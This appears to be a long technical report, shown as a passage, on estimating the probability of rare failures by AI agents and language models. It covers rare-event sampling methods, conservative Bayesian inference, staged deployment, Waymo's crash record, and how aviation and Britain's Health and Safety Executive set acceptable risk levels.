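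Eshra and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to reason at length, to find the chance of an answer longer than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about 33.5% of the last group of answers passed 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335.

This took 3,700 runs. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have found about one such answer on average. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 0.013, from 1,900 runs. RareTrap requires only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

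The result is an estimate without a guarantee. Eshra and colleagues compared it with direct sampling in four cases and found good agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events. The estimate also applies only to their artificial prompts, not to real use. For one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, the chance of an overlong answer was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.9% with prompts built from another model's. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet, which suggests that these prompts are very unlike what customers write.

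Testing in stages helps only if some measure rises as a failure approaches. For overlong answers, length is an obvious choice. A refund goes either to the right account or to the wrong one, so the company would need an indirect measure, such as the probability the agent assigns to the wrong account number before it chooses. If some wrong payments happen without that measure rising first, the stages will direct testing away from them.

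### A comparison with known answers

Most of these methods are hard to check because nobody knows the true probability of a very rare event. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) solved this by using very small models and a simple event. The event was that the model's first choice of next token after a random prompt is a given token. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates. Importance sampling estimated those rates better on average than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

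*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same data and questioned that ranking. For the rarest events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, importance sampling often found no prompt that produced the token, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had removed these zeros by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

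The best of the older activation-based methods never gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method, which moves through the model's activations in stages, was closer to the truth on average but varied more from one token to another. It scored better than the older method when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but worse when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. A company more worried about missing a disaster than about a false alarm might reasonably prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate on average.

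### Adding up the harmful answers

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who finds a harmful answer can therefore calculate exactly how likely the model is to give it. Different answers are mutually exclusive, so adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found gives a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer to that prompt.

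The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token and is too large to search completely. Nazeri and colleagues use patterns in the model's activations to choose which branches to follow. Once the beginning of an answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful and add the whole branch's probability to a running total. If the patterns are misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the total is still a valid lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer.

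In one experiment, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a limit of about 1,000 generated tokens. Direct sampling produced no harmful answers, giving a 95% interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search gave a lower limit of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so if ten million people sent that prompt with the same settings, the model would give at least about four harmful answers on average.

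A company that accepts at most one harmful answer in ten million to that prompt can conclude that this model fails the requirement, and the conclusion doesn't depend on β. But a low total can never show that a model passes, because the search may have missed harmful answers. Zero is a valid lower limit for every model, even a very dangerous one. In this experiment, the true probability could have been anywhere from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to about 5%, more than a 100,000-fold range.

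A search could in principle set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer by adding up the probabilities of the harmless answers it finds, since harmful answers can have at most the probability that remains. But each long answer is so improbable that the search would cover only a tiny part of the total probability, and the limit would stay close to 100%.

The lower limit also depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful answers. In three of the four experiments, the judge only checked for three forbidden terms, so a refusal that mentioned one of them would count as harmful. In those experiments, the limit strictly applies to the use of the terms.

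The table compares the methods.

| Method | What varies by chance | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Prompt and answer | Probabilities of answers, or many answers per prompt | Estimate |
| Importance sampling of answers (Angell and colleagues) | Answer | Weights | Estimate |
| Importance sampling of prompts (Kim and colleagues) | Prompt and answer | Answers only, plus a template for prompts | Estimate with an approximate interval |
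| Importance sampling with a limit (Dietrich and colleagues) | Operating conditions | Simulator | Upper limit with a stated confidence |
| Stages, from outside (Eshra and colleagues) | Mainly the prompt | Answers only | Estimate |
| Stages, from inside (Parulekar and Liu) | Prompt | Activations | Estimate |
| Adding up answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | Answer | Activations and token probabilities | Certain lower limit |

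### Failures of an unseen kind

All these savings depend on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the refund agent mishandles disputed requests as before, but also mishandles every request that involves a gift card, which is one real request in 10,000. V is now 0.0002. An evaluator who doesn't know about the gift cards runs the same test of 1,000 episodes, half of them disputed requests. There is a 95% chance that the test includes no gift card requests, in which case the evaluator will report a V of about 0.0001 with a standard error of 14%.

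Most of the remaining tests contain one gift card request. Its violation has a weight of 1.998 and raises the estimate to about 0.0021, ten times the true value. The average over all possible tests is exactly right, but almost no single test gives a result near 0.0002. The small standard error is misleading because it comes entirely from failures the evaluator already knew about.

Extrapolation has the same weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common prompts can predict the rare scores. Even a sample of real conversations, as in deployment simulation, will miss types of conversation that are rare enough.

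No choice of test requests can bring a 95% confidence upper limit on the failure rate below the rule of three's 3/N, where N is the number of test episodes, without an assumption about where the agent fails. Whatever mix the evaluator chooses, some group of requests will make up a share v of real use and no more than v of the test. If the agent failed on exactly that group, its failure rate in real use would be v, but the test would miss the failures with probability at least (1 − v)^N, which is more than 5% for any v below about 3/N. The limit has to allow for that possibility.

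Targeting can make the guaranteed limit worse. In the test where half the requests are disputed, all other requests appear about half as often as they would in an ordinary sample, so the lowest possible limit is about 6/N. For 1,000 episodes that is 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary test with no failures. Targeting can still tighten a limit well above this minimum, because it helps measure the known failures more precisely.

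Kim and colleagues, for example, found no failures for some combinations of model and problem, so the search had no failures to use as a guide. For those combinations, they reported the ordinary exact upper limit on the failure rate, which was 0.00053% after a million runs.

An assumption about where failures occur can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ordinary testing needs 30 million episodes without a violation to support a limit of one violation a day. If the company could assume that the agent fails only on disputed requests, which are one in 1,000, it would only need to show that the agent mishandles at most one disputed request in 10,000, which takes 30,000 disputed requests without a violation.

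But the assumption implies that the agent almost never fails on the other 99.9% of requests. For the limit to hold, those failures would have to be much rarer than one in ten million, and testing that directly would take more than the thirty million episodes the company hoped to avoid. The company would need some other reason to believe it, such as payment software that blocks any undisputed refund to an account other than the one that paid.

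## What can prior knowledge and operating experience add?

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how its developers checked it, how similar systems have performed, or which payments the company's other software would block. The rule of three uses none of this information. Bayesian inference can combine it with the test results, but the evaluator first has to express it as a prior for V.

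### Why the prior matters so much when failures are rare

After a clean test, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each V by (1 − V)^N, the chance that an agent with that V would pass, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A test of 10,000 episodes hardly changes the odds between V = 10⁻⁵ and V = 10⁻⁶, because agents with either value usually pass it.

Suppose two evaluators agree that the refund agent's V is either 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. One thinks the two values are equally likely, and the other is 90% sure of the lower value. After 10,000 clean episodes, the first is 52% sure of the lower value and the second is 91% sure. The first would need about 244,000 clean episodes to become as confident as the second was at the start.

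Few people can supply a trustworthy prior. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out that people known to judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right. An expert in critical software, however, sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

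### Using the worst prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks evaluators only for the beliefs they can defend. It then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst answer. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, began with an expert who is willing to state only one belief, that V is at most y with probability 1 − x. In the worst case, V is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong, so the average V is

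(1 − x)y + x.

If an evaluator is 99% confident that V is at most 10⁻⁵, the average value of V could therefore be as high as about 1%, or 100,000 violations a day. Almost all of this comes from the 1% chance that V is above 10⁻⁵.

The paper responded to a common shortcut in safety assessment, in which someone who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is no higher than 10⁻⁵ treats the weaker claim of 10⁻³ as certain. Bishop and colleagues saw similar reasoning during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, when experts could not agree that the evidence supported 10⁻⁴ for its protection software and the regulators accepted 10⁻³. By the formula, the shortcut is justified only if the doubt about the 10⁻⁵ claim is below about 0.1%.

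Supporting a second, weaker claim can greatly reduce the average failure rate. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a 90% belief in a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ and a 10% chance that the rate is 10⁻². The average is about 10⁻³. If the analyst can show that the rate would be no worse than 10⁻⁴ even if the main claim were wrong, the average falls to about 10⁻⁵.

Clean episodes help even more. An agent with V = 1 would fail its first episode, so the worst-case prior now places the remaining probability at a value of V that could plausibly survive the test, about 0.00011 after 10,000 clean episodes. For the evaluator with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵, the worst-case average falls from 100,000 violations a day to 104. For one who began with only 50% confidence, it is about 380 after the test. These figures are averages, while the rule of three's 3,000 is a limit, so they are not directly comparable,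 but the prior belief clearly adds information. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases of this kind for the chance that software will keep running without failure.

### When too many clean results are suspicious

An evaluator who knows how strongly test results are correlated can calculate the effective sample size. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an evaluator who only suspects correlation. In its model, V is the agent's failure probability and λ is the probability that another failure follows a failure. The results are independent if λ = V. If λ = 1, every result repeats the first, so even a bad agent passes a test of any length with probability 1 − V.

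Three hypothetical assessors started with between 60% and 83% confidence that V was at most 10⁻⁴, and each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation. As clean results accumulated, their worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

This happens because we expect even a good agent to fail eventually. If episodes are independent, an agent with V = 10⁻⁵ has only a 0.005% chance of a million clean episodes. If every result instead repeated the first, the test would probably stay clean however long it ran. A very long clean record can therefore be evidence of a problem with the test, such as episodes that are too easy or a judge that misses violations.

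An occasional failure can be reassuring for the same reason. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that confidence in a limit can approach certainty when the record includes some failures, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against strong correlation. The fall in confidence also depends on assessors assigning no probability to V being exactly zero. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that doubts about independence matter much less when assessors assign some probability to that value.

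### The probability of perfection

If V is exactly zero, the system will never commit a violation, however much people use it. Software engineers call this "perfection", though here the system only has to be free of the violations in question. The refund agent would need a V of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to have a 90% chance of a year without violations. A 90% probability that V is zero gives at least a 90% chance of no violations over a year, a century or any other period.

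Strigini and Povyakalo combine this belief with a clean test. Let P₀ be the prior probability that V = 0. They prove that in the worst prior, all the remaining probability is at a single value, q. After N clean episodes, the chance of at least one violation in the next M is

(1 − P₀)(1 − q)^N [1 − (1 − q)^M] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^N].

The worst q is again an intermediate value, as in the earlier calculation of passing a test and then failing. For P₀ = 0.9 and M = N, the chance is greatest when (1 − q)^N is about 0.487, which for 10,000 episodes means q is about 0.000072. The formula then gives 0.1 × 0.487 × 0.513 / 0.949, or about 2.6%.

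| Further episodes | Worst-case chance of a violation if P₀ = 90% | If P₀ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| N/10 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| N | 2.6% | 17% |
| 10N | 7.3% | 40% |
| 100N | 9.5% | 48% |
| Any number | Below 10% | Below 50% |

Under Littlewood and Strigini's prior, by comparison, the chance of a violation in another N episodes was 50%. But the test adds less as M grows, and the bottom row depends entirely on the prior. The worst q also changes with M, so an evaluator has to repeat the calculation for each new value of M.

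A prior belief of 90% needs strong support. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, think it is plausible for a very simple and thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It may also be plausible when a formal proof rules out a particular kind of failure. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, look for support in the records of similar systems built by the same process. But nobody knows whether those systems were perfect, only that they ran for a long time without failing.

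Even strong evidence that a system is perfect doesn't show how bad the system would be if it weren't. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance system had a defect that made the loss of the mission certain. A single realistic test would have revealed the defect.

### Can a language model be perfect?

When a language model samples its words ordinarily, every possible token has a probability above zero, so the model has at least a tiny chance of writing any text that would count as a violation. Developers can make many outputs impossible for a given prompt by excluding improbable tokens or making the model always choose the most probable one, but the model may still produce a violation on another. Broadwater varied the randomness of four models' answers and found that three had broadly stable failure rates over the range tested.

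V = 0 is therefore plausible only if something outside the model makes the violation impossible. An agent without access to the payment system cannot send money, whatever it writes. If it has access, a rule in the payment software can still block refunds to the wrong account. It is far more realistic for the evaluator to look for evidence that this rule is perfect than that the model is. The rule cannot prevent violations that consist only of words, such as falsely telling a customer that the company owes them nothing.

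A rule that is probably perfect also reduces the problem of correlated failures between an agent and its checker. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for two protective systems, one with a known failure probability and one that may be perfect. The chance that both fail on the same demand is at most the first system's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect second system fails whenever the first does, so nobody has to estimate how often the two fail together.

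If the refund agent sends at most 0.03% of refunds to the wrong account, and there is a 1% chance that the payment rule has a flaw, the average rate of wrong payments is at most 0.0003 × 0.01, or 3 × 10⁻⁶. That is an average of at most 30 a day instead of 3,000, though there is actually a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of up to 3,000 a day. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise accepts containment as a complement to testing, if evaluators state its limitations explicitly.

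*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) also considers a belief that V is extremely small rather than zero. This works almost as well as a belief in perfection, as long as the expected number of violations at that small value stays close to zero. At V = 10⁻⁹, the refund agent would have a 1% chance of a violation in a day but a 97% chance in a year. The evaluator would also need some reason other than ordinary testing to believe that V is that small.

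### Releasing a system in stages

If a company can't show in advance that an agent is safe enough for full use, it can release the agent to a few customers and expand only while nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping", because failure-free operation at one stage supports expanding to the next.

The pass-then-fail formula bounds the risk without any prior. If each stage adds 10% to past exposure (M = N/10), the chance of passing everything so far and then failing in the next stage is at most 3.5%, whatever V is. The table shows the effect of larger stages as total exposure grows from 10,000 episodes to one billion.

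| Exposure added by each stage | Worst-case chance of passing so far and failing in the next stage | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 121 |
| 50% | 15% | 29 |
| 100% | 25% | 17 |
| 900% | 70% | 5 |

The 3.5% applies to each stage separately. An agent with V = 10⁻⁷ would almost certainly commit a violation before reaching one billion episodes. But if the company halts the release at the first violation, it will have one or a few violations instead of about 100.

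This benefit depends on the company noticing the violation quickly. If it discovers the refund agent's wrong payments within a day, it could reach one billion episodes in about six months, with the daily limit of ten million requests slowing the later stages. If customers take a month to complain, the company has to wait a month after each stage, so 121 stages take ten years. The company's records also need enough detail. A log might show that a safety monitor made a mistake without showing whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds that such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to interpret it cautiously.

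The first violation must also be one that the company and everyone else can survive. Halting after one wrong refund limits the loss to that refund and any others already in progress. If a single episode could cause a catastrophe, halting afterwards would not prevent it.

Finally, the agent and its use have to stay the same, and early stages may be too small to include every kind of request. For example, Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test vehicle can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. They suggest carrying evidence over to a new version if developers can convincingly show that the change did not reduce safety.

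Evidence from before a change may add only a little after it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving vehicle moving to new conditions, where an assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle will do no worse there than before. After 200 clean runs in the new conditions, the worst-case confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old conditions raised it to 89.9%, where it was levelling off.

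If the assessor also has some prior belief that V is zero, a method from Bishop and colleagues can use it to calculate how long a system can run before the risk becomes too high. With a prior belief of 92%, a record with no violations gives 95% confidence in five times as much further operation without one. For a fleet of constant size, one clean year supports another five. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total exposure grows with the square of time, so one clean year supports only about another year and a half. Any violation disproves V = 0, so the calculation no longer applies.

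### What the driverless record shows

Self-driving cars have provided the kind of operating experience that this method requires. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Based on the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would need to drive 275 million miles to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

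Prior knowledge can lower the first figure. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to road tests. Bishop and colleagues cite a case in which an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target of about one death per 100 million miles. The assessor then needs only 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that the cars meet the target. That distance is enough because the assessor's doubt only has to fall from 10% to 5%, and a car slightly worse than the target has a little under a 50% chance of driving that far without a death. But the assessor has to justify the initial 90% confidence before the cars drive those miles.

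When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained drivers ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The numbers in the first three rows below are derived from the differences Waymo published between the two, and the last row uses the national death rate from 2013.

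| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Death alone | About 3 | Included in the row above |

The record is large enough to settle the first two rows for the places where Waymo operates. The injury benchmark is adjusted upward to account for the approximately 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

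The third row is also clear despite the small number of crashes, because three observed crashes give a 95% upper limit of about eight over the same distance, far below 58. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

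These figures come from Waymo's own analysis, though anybody can check them against the crash reports that federal rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study, supports the general conclusion. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The improvement is smaller for the second kind of crash, which depends more on other drivers.

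The record doesn't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance. If none of Waymo's three most serious crashes was fatal, the 95% upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. One death would raise the limit to about 1.75. The low number of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, but this is an inference from less severe crashes. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark for city streets, because it includes deaths on motorways and country roads.

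Results from these cities may not hold elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, and IIHS's president says the evidence comes from a "limited scale". Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways, so its comparison provides no direct evidence about freeway driving.

Waymo's exposure has also grown quickly. Quartz reports a total of over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet added up to about 23% in the following three months. For any given kind of crash, whatever its underlying rate, the chance of having none through March and then at least one in those three months was at most about 8%. That calculation treats miles as independent, so it doesn't cover a faulty update that reaches every car at once.

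## How should an acceptable level of risk be chosen?

Testing can show that an agent meets a risk limit, but people have to decide what the limit should be. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, which assumes that human drivers set the right standard. An evaluator who tests the refund agent against ε = 0.0003 also needs a reason for choosing that number.

### From tolerable harm to ε

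One way to choose ε is to start from the harm. The company defines a violation and how serious it is, sets the largest number of violations it will tolerate in a period, and divides by the number of episodes in that period:

ε = H / M,

where H is the tolerable number of violations and M is the exposure.

Suppose a wrong refund costs the company $40 on average, and the company will tolerate losing $1 million a year to wrong refunds. H is then 25,000 wrong refunds a year. With 3.65 billion requests a year, ε is about 6.8 × 10⁻⁶. A test of about 440,000 episodes with no wrong refunds would support that bound at 95% confidence.

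Serious harm requires a much lower limit. Suppose a health advice service handles one billion episodes a day and tolerates ten serious violations a year. M is 365 billion, so

ε = 10 / (3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹.

By the rule of three, supporting this limit takes about 1.1 × 10¹¹ test episodes without a violation, or 109 days of the service's entire traffic. Substituting H/M for ε in the rule gives N ≈ 3M/H, so the size of the test relative to a year's use depends only on H. For example, a company that tolerates 3,000 violations a year has to test one episode for every thousand it will run in a year of deployment.

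If H is the number of injuries instead of the number of violations, the company also needs to know how often a violation injures somebody. If one in 100 pieces of dangerous advice does, the service could give 1,000 of them a year and expect ten injuries, so ε could be 100 times higher. But the company can't estimate this rate from the test, because a test episode ends before anybody acts on the advice. If the true rate is one in ten, the company should expect 100 injuries a year instead of ten.

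The period a risk limit covers also matters. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that twelve months would fit a company's business cycle, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year limit could miss that risk. They also think a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because the companies sell their services globally.

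A company with several kinds of serious violation has to divide H among them or set one limit for all of them combined. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators of rocket launches switched from the first method to the second. The regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and now allow 100 in a million for all three together. The total rose only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch can now offset more risk from debris with less from blast. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes dividing an AI system's total by source, with separate budgets for its data, hardware and model, but acknowledges that the system's behaviour alone may not reveal which of the three caused a problem.

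### When use grows

A company that keeps H fixed has to lower ε whenever its traffic grows. If it keeps ε fixed, the harm grows with use. If the health service's traffic doubles five times, ten serious violations a year become 320, even though each episode is as safe as before. A customer can use a per-episode limit to judge the risk of one conversation, but the limit doesn't cap the total harm to society.

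A separate total for each company has the same weakness, because ten companies that each tolerate ten violations a year may together cause a hundred. To limit the sum, someone has to set one total for all the companies and divide it among them. If a regulator divides it in proportion to use, every company gets the same ε, which is the shared total divided by the industry's total exposure. At Graphite's estimate of 76 billion sessions a month for six chatbots, a shared total of ten violations a year gives ε ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Under proportional shares, every company would have to lower its violation rate as the industry grew, even if its own traffic had not changed. Equal shares would avoid that but would let a small company sell a much riskier product than a large one.

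Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting limits on risk. A company is also badly placed to manage a shared limit on total harm, because it can't see its rivals' failures and would profit from giving itself a large share. A national regulator could manage such a limit for harm within its own country, but a worldwide limit would require an agreement between governments.

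### Average harm, any harm or mass harm

So far H has been an average. If violations are independent and V is exactly at the limit, the health service has a 42% chance of more than ten serious violations in a year. A company can set a stricter target, such as a 95% chance of no more than ten, or a small chance of having any. The table gives the limit on V for each target, assuming 365 billion episodes a year.

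| Target for one year | Limit on V | Clean test episodes at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ten violations on average | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 110 billion |
| 95% chance of at most ten violations | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 180 billion |
| At most a 5% chance of any violation | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 21 trillion |
| At most a 1% chance of any violation | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 110 trillion |

A limit on the average works for harms that are common, limited and fixable, such as wrong refunds, because two of them are about twice as bad as one. A limit on the chance of any violation makes sense when even one would be intolerable, such as an agent helping someone release a dangerous virus. This second limit is a poor target for ordinary harms because a company can meet it with rare but enormous failures.

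Neither target controls mass failures well. An average of ten violations a year could come from a 1% chance each year of an event that causes 1,000 violations at once. Where many copies share a model, or many people depend on one service, the company also needs to limit the chance of such an event, for example to one in 10,000 a year. It can't derive that limit from ε, because the size of an event depends on how many copies fail together. But it can reduce the size directly. For example, payment software that stops all refunds when the day's total looks abnormal would limit a mass failure without changing V.

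*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) requires an AI system's decision rule to keep the probability of a violation below one threshold and the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes below another. The second threshold can distinguish between systems that have the same average loss but different worst cases. In the earlier example of a million copies with one violation a day on average, the worst 1% of days average about four violations if the copies fail independently and 100 if they all fail together.

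### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft engineers have worked backwards from accident rates to acceptable failure rates since the 1960s. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how British regulators did this for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those came from the aircraft's systems. They concluded that systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours.

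Checking that every possible system failure together met this limit proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The figure therefore comes from a past accident rate, a rough percentage and a convenient round number. The FAA still uses it, on the grounds that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It allows higher probabilities for less severe failures.

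| Severity | Possible effect | Highest average probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

An AI company could draw up a similar scale, with one ε for rude answers and a far lower one for dangerous medical advice. The division by 100 would be harder to copy, because engineers can list the systems whose failure would bring down an aircraft, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can cause serious harm.

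The FAA also warns that its values are not targets for the accident rate, and that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A separate rule forbids designs in which a single failure could lead to a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. Engineers therefore usually reach 10⁻⁹ by designing the system so that only several failures together would lead to a catastrophe, and they have to look for common causes that could cause those failures together. Applied to AI, the single-failure rule would exclude any design in which one model's mistake was enough to cause a catastrophe, however well the model had done in tests. The developer would have to add a barrier that doesn't fail for the same reasons as the model.

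### British limits for workers and the public

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), starts from the risk to a person instead of the failure rate of a machine. It divides risks into three regions. A risk is normally unacceptable if it gives a worker more than a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a year, or a member of the public more than one in 10,000. A risk below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

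That last condition means a company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so meeting the upper limit is not enough. Suppose the same principle applied to refunds. The company would have to adopt a payment rule that costs $50,000 a year and prevents $500,000 of losses, even if the agent already met its ε. A second model that checks every request, at one cent each, would cost $36.5 million a year and prevent at most $1 million of losses, so the company could leave it out.

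HSE says the upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most do much better. In construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000. HSE also acts on some risks below the lower limit. Gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level, but HSE still took action against landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises the way industry uses these limits.

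The three regions go back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its advice to inspectors but did not intend to change the principles.

Limits on individual risk allow a great deal of harm when a product has many users. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users had a one in a million chance of dying because of it in a year, each user's risk would be broadly acceptable under HSE's guideline, but about 1,200 people would die. HSE notes that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society won't accept.

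### Accidents that kill many people

For accidents with many victims, HSE uses an F–N curve, which shows the frequency F with which an event might kill at least N people. In this case only, N is the number of deaths. HSE's limit for a major industrial site is one point on such a curve. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year.

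This number came from a political decision. HSE studied the risk to people living near the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE then used that judgement as a guide for other sites. It warns, however, that the resulting limit may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

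Extending the limit to larger accidents requires choosing how steeply the curve falls. If an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare, an accident with 500 deaths would be tolerable at a probability of one in 50,000 a year. Someone especially averse to large disasters would choose a steeper curve. Regulators disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

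A developer could draw the same kind of curve for an AI service, with the number of violations in one event on the horizontal axis. HSE assesses all the units one company controls in one place as a single activity, so that a company can't meet the limit by dividing its plant on paper. By the same reasoning, a developer should count all copies of a model together.

HSE is also stricter about new housing near a chemical plant than about houses already there, because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing development safe. The same reasoning supports stricter limits before a model's release than after millions of people depend on it.

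### Four views of what is acceptable

Supporters of an absolute limit on risk hold that everybody has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever others gain from putting them at risk. This matters for AI because the person harmed may never have used the product. The refund agent's owner saves on wages, while the customer whose money goes astray gets nothing in return. Koessler and colleagues add the practical reason that a company that has already spent heavily on a model will be tempted to find the model's risk acceptable, so it should have to set its limit before it sees the risk estimate.

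HSE replies that absolute limits can push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, at great expense and for little benefit. Such limits can also forbid something that would save lives. For example, a limit of five deaths a year would rule out a diagnostic system whose mistakes kill ten patients a year but which saves 1,000 others. The range of limits for 1,000 deaths also suggests that no particular number follows from the right to protection, although that is no reason to have no limit.

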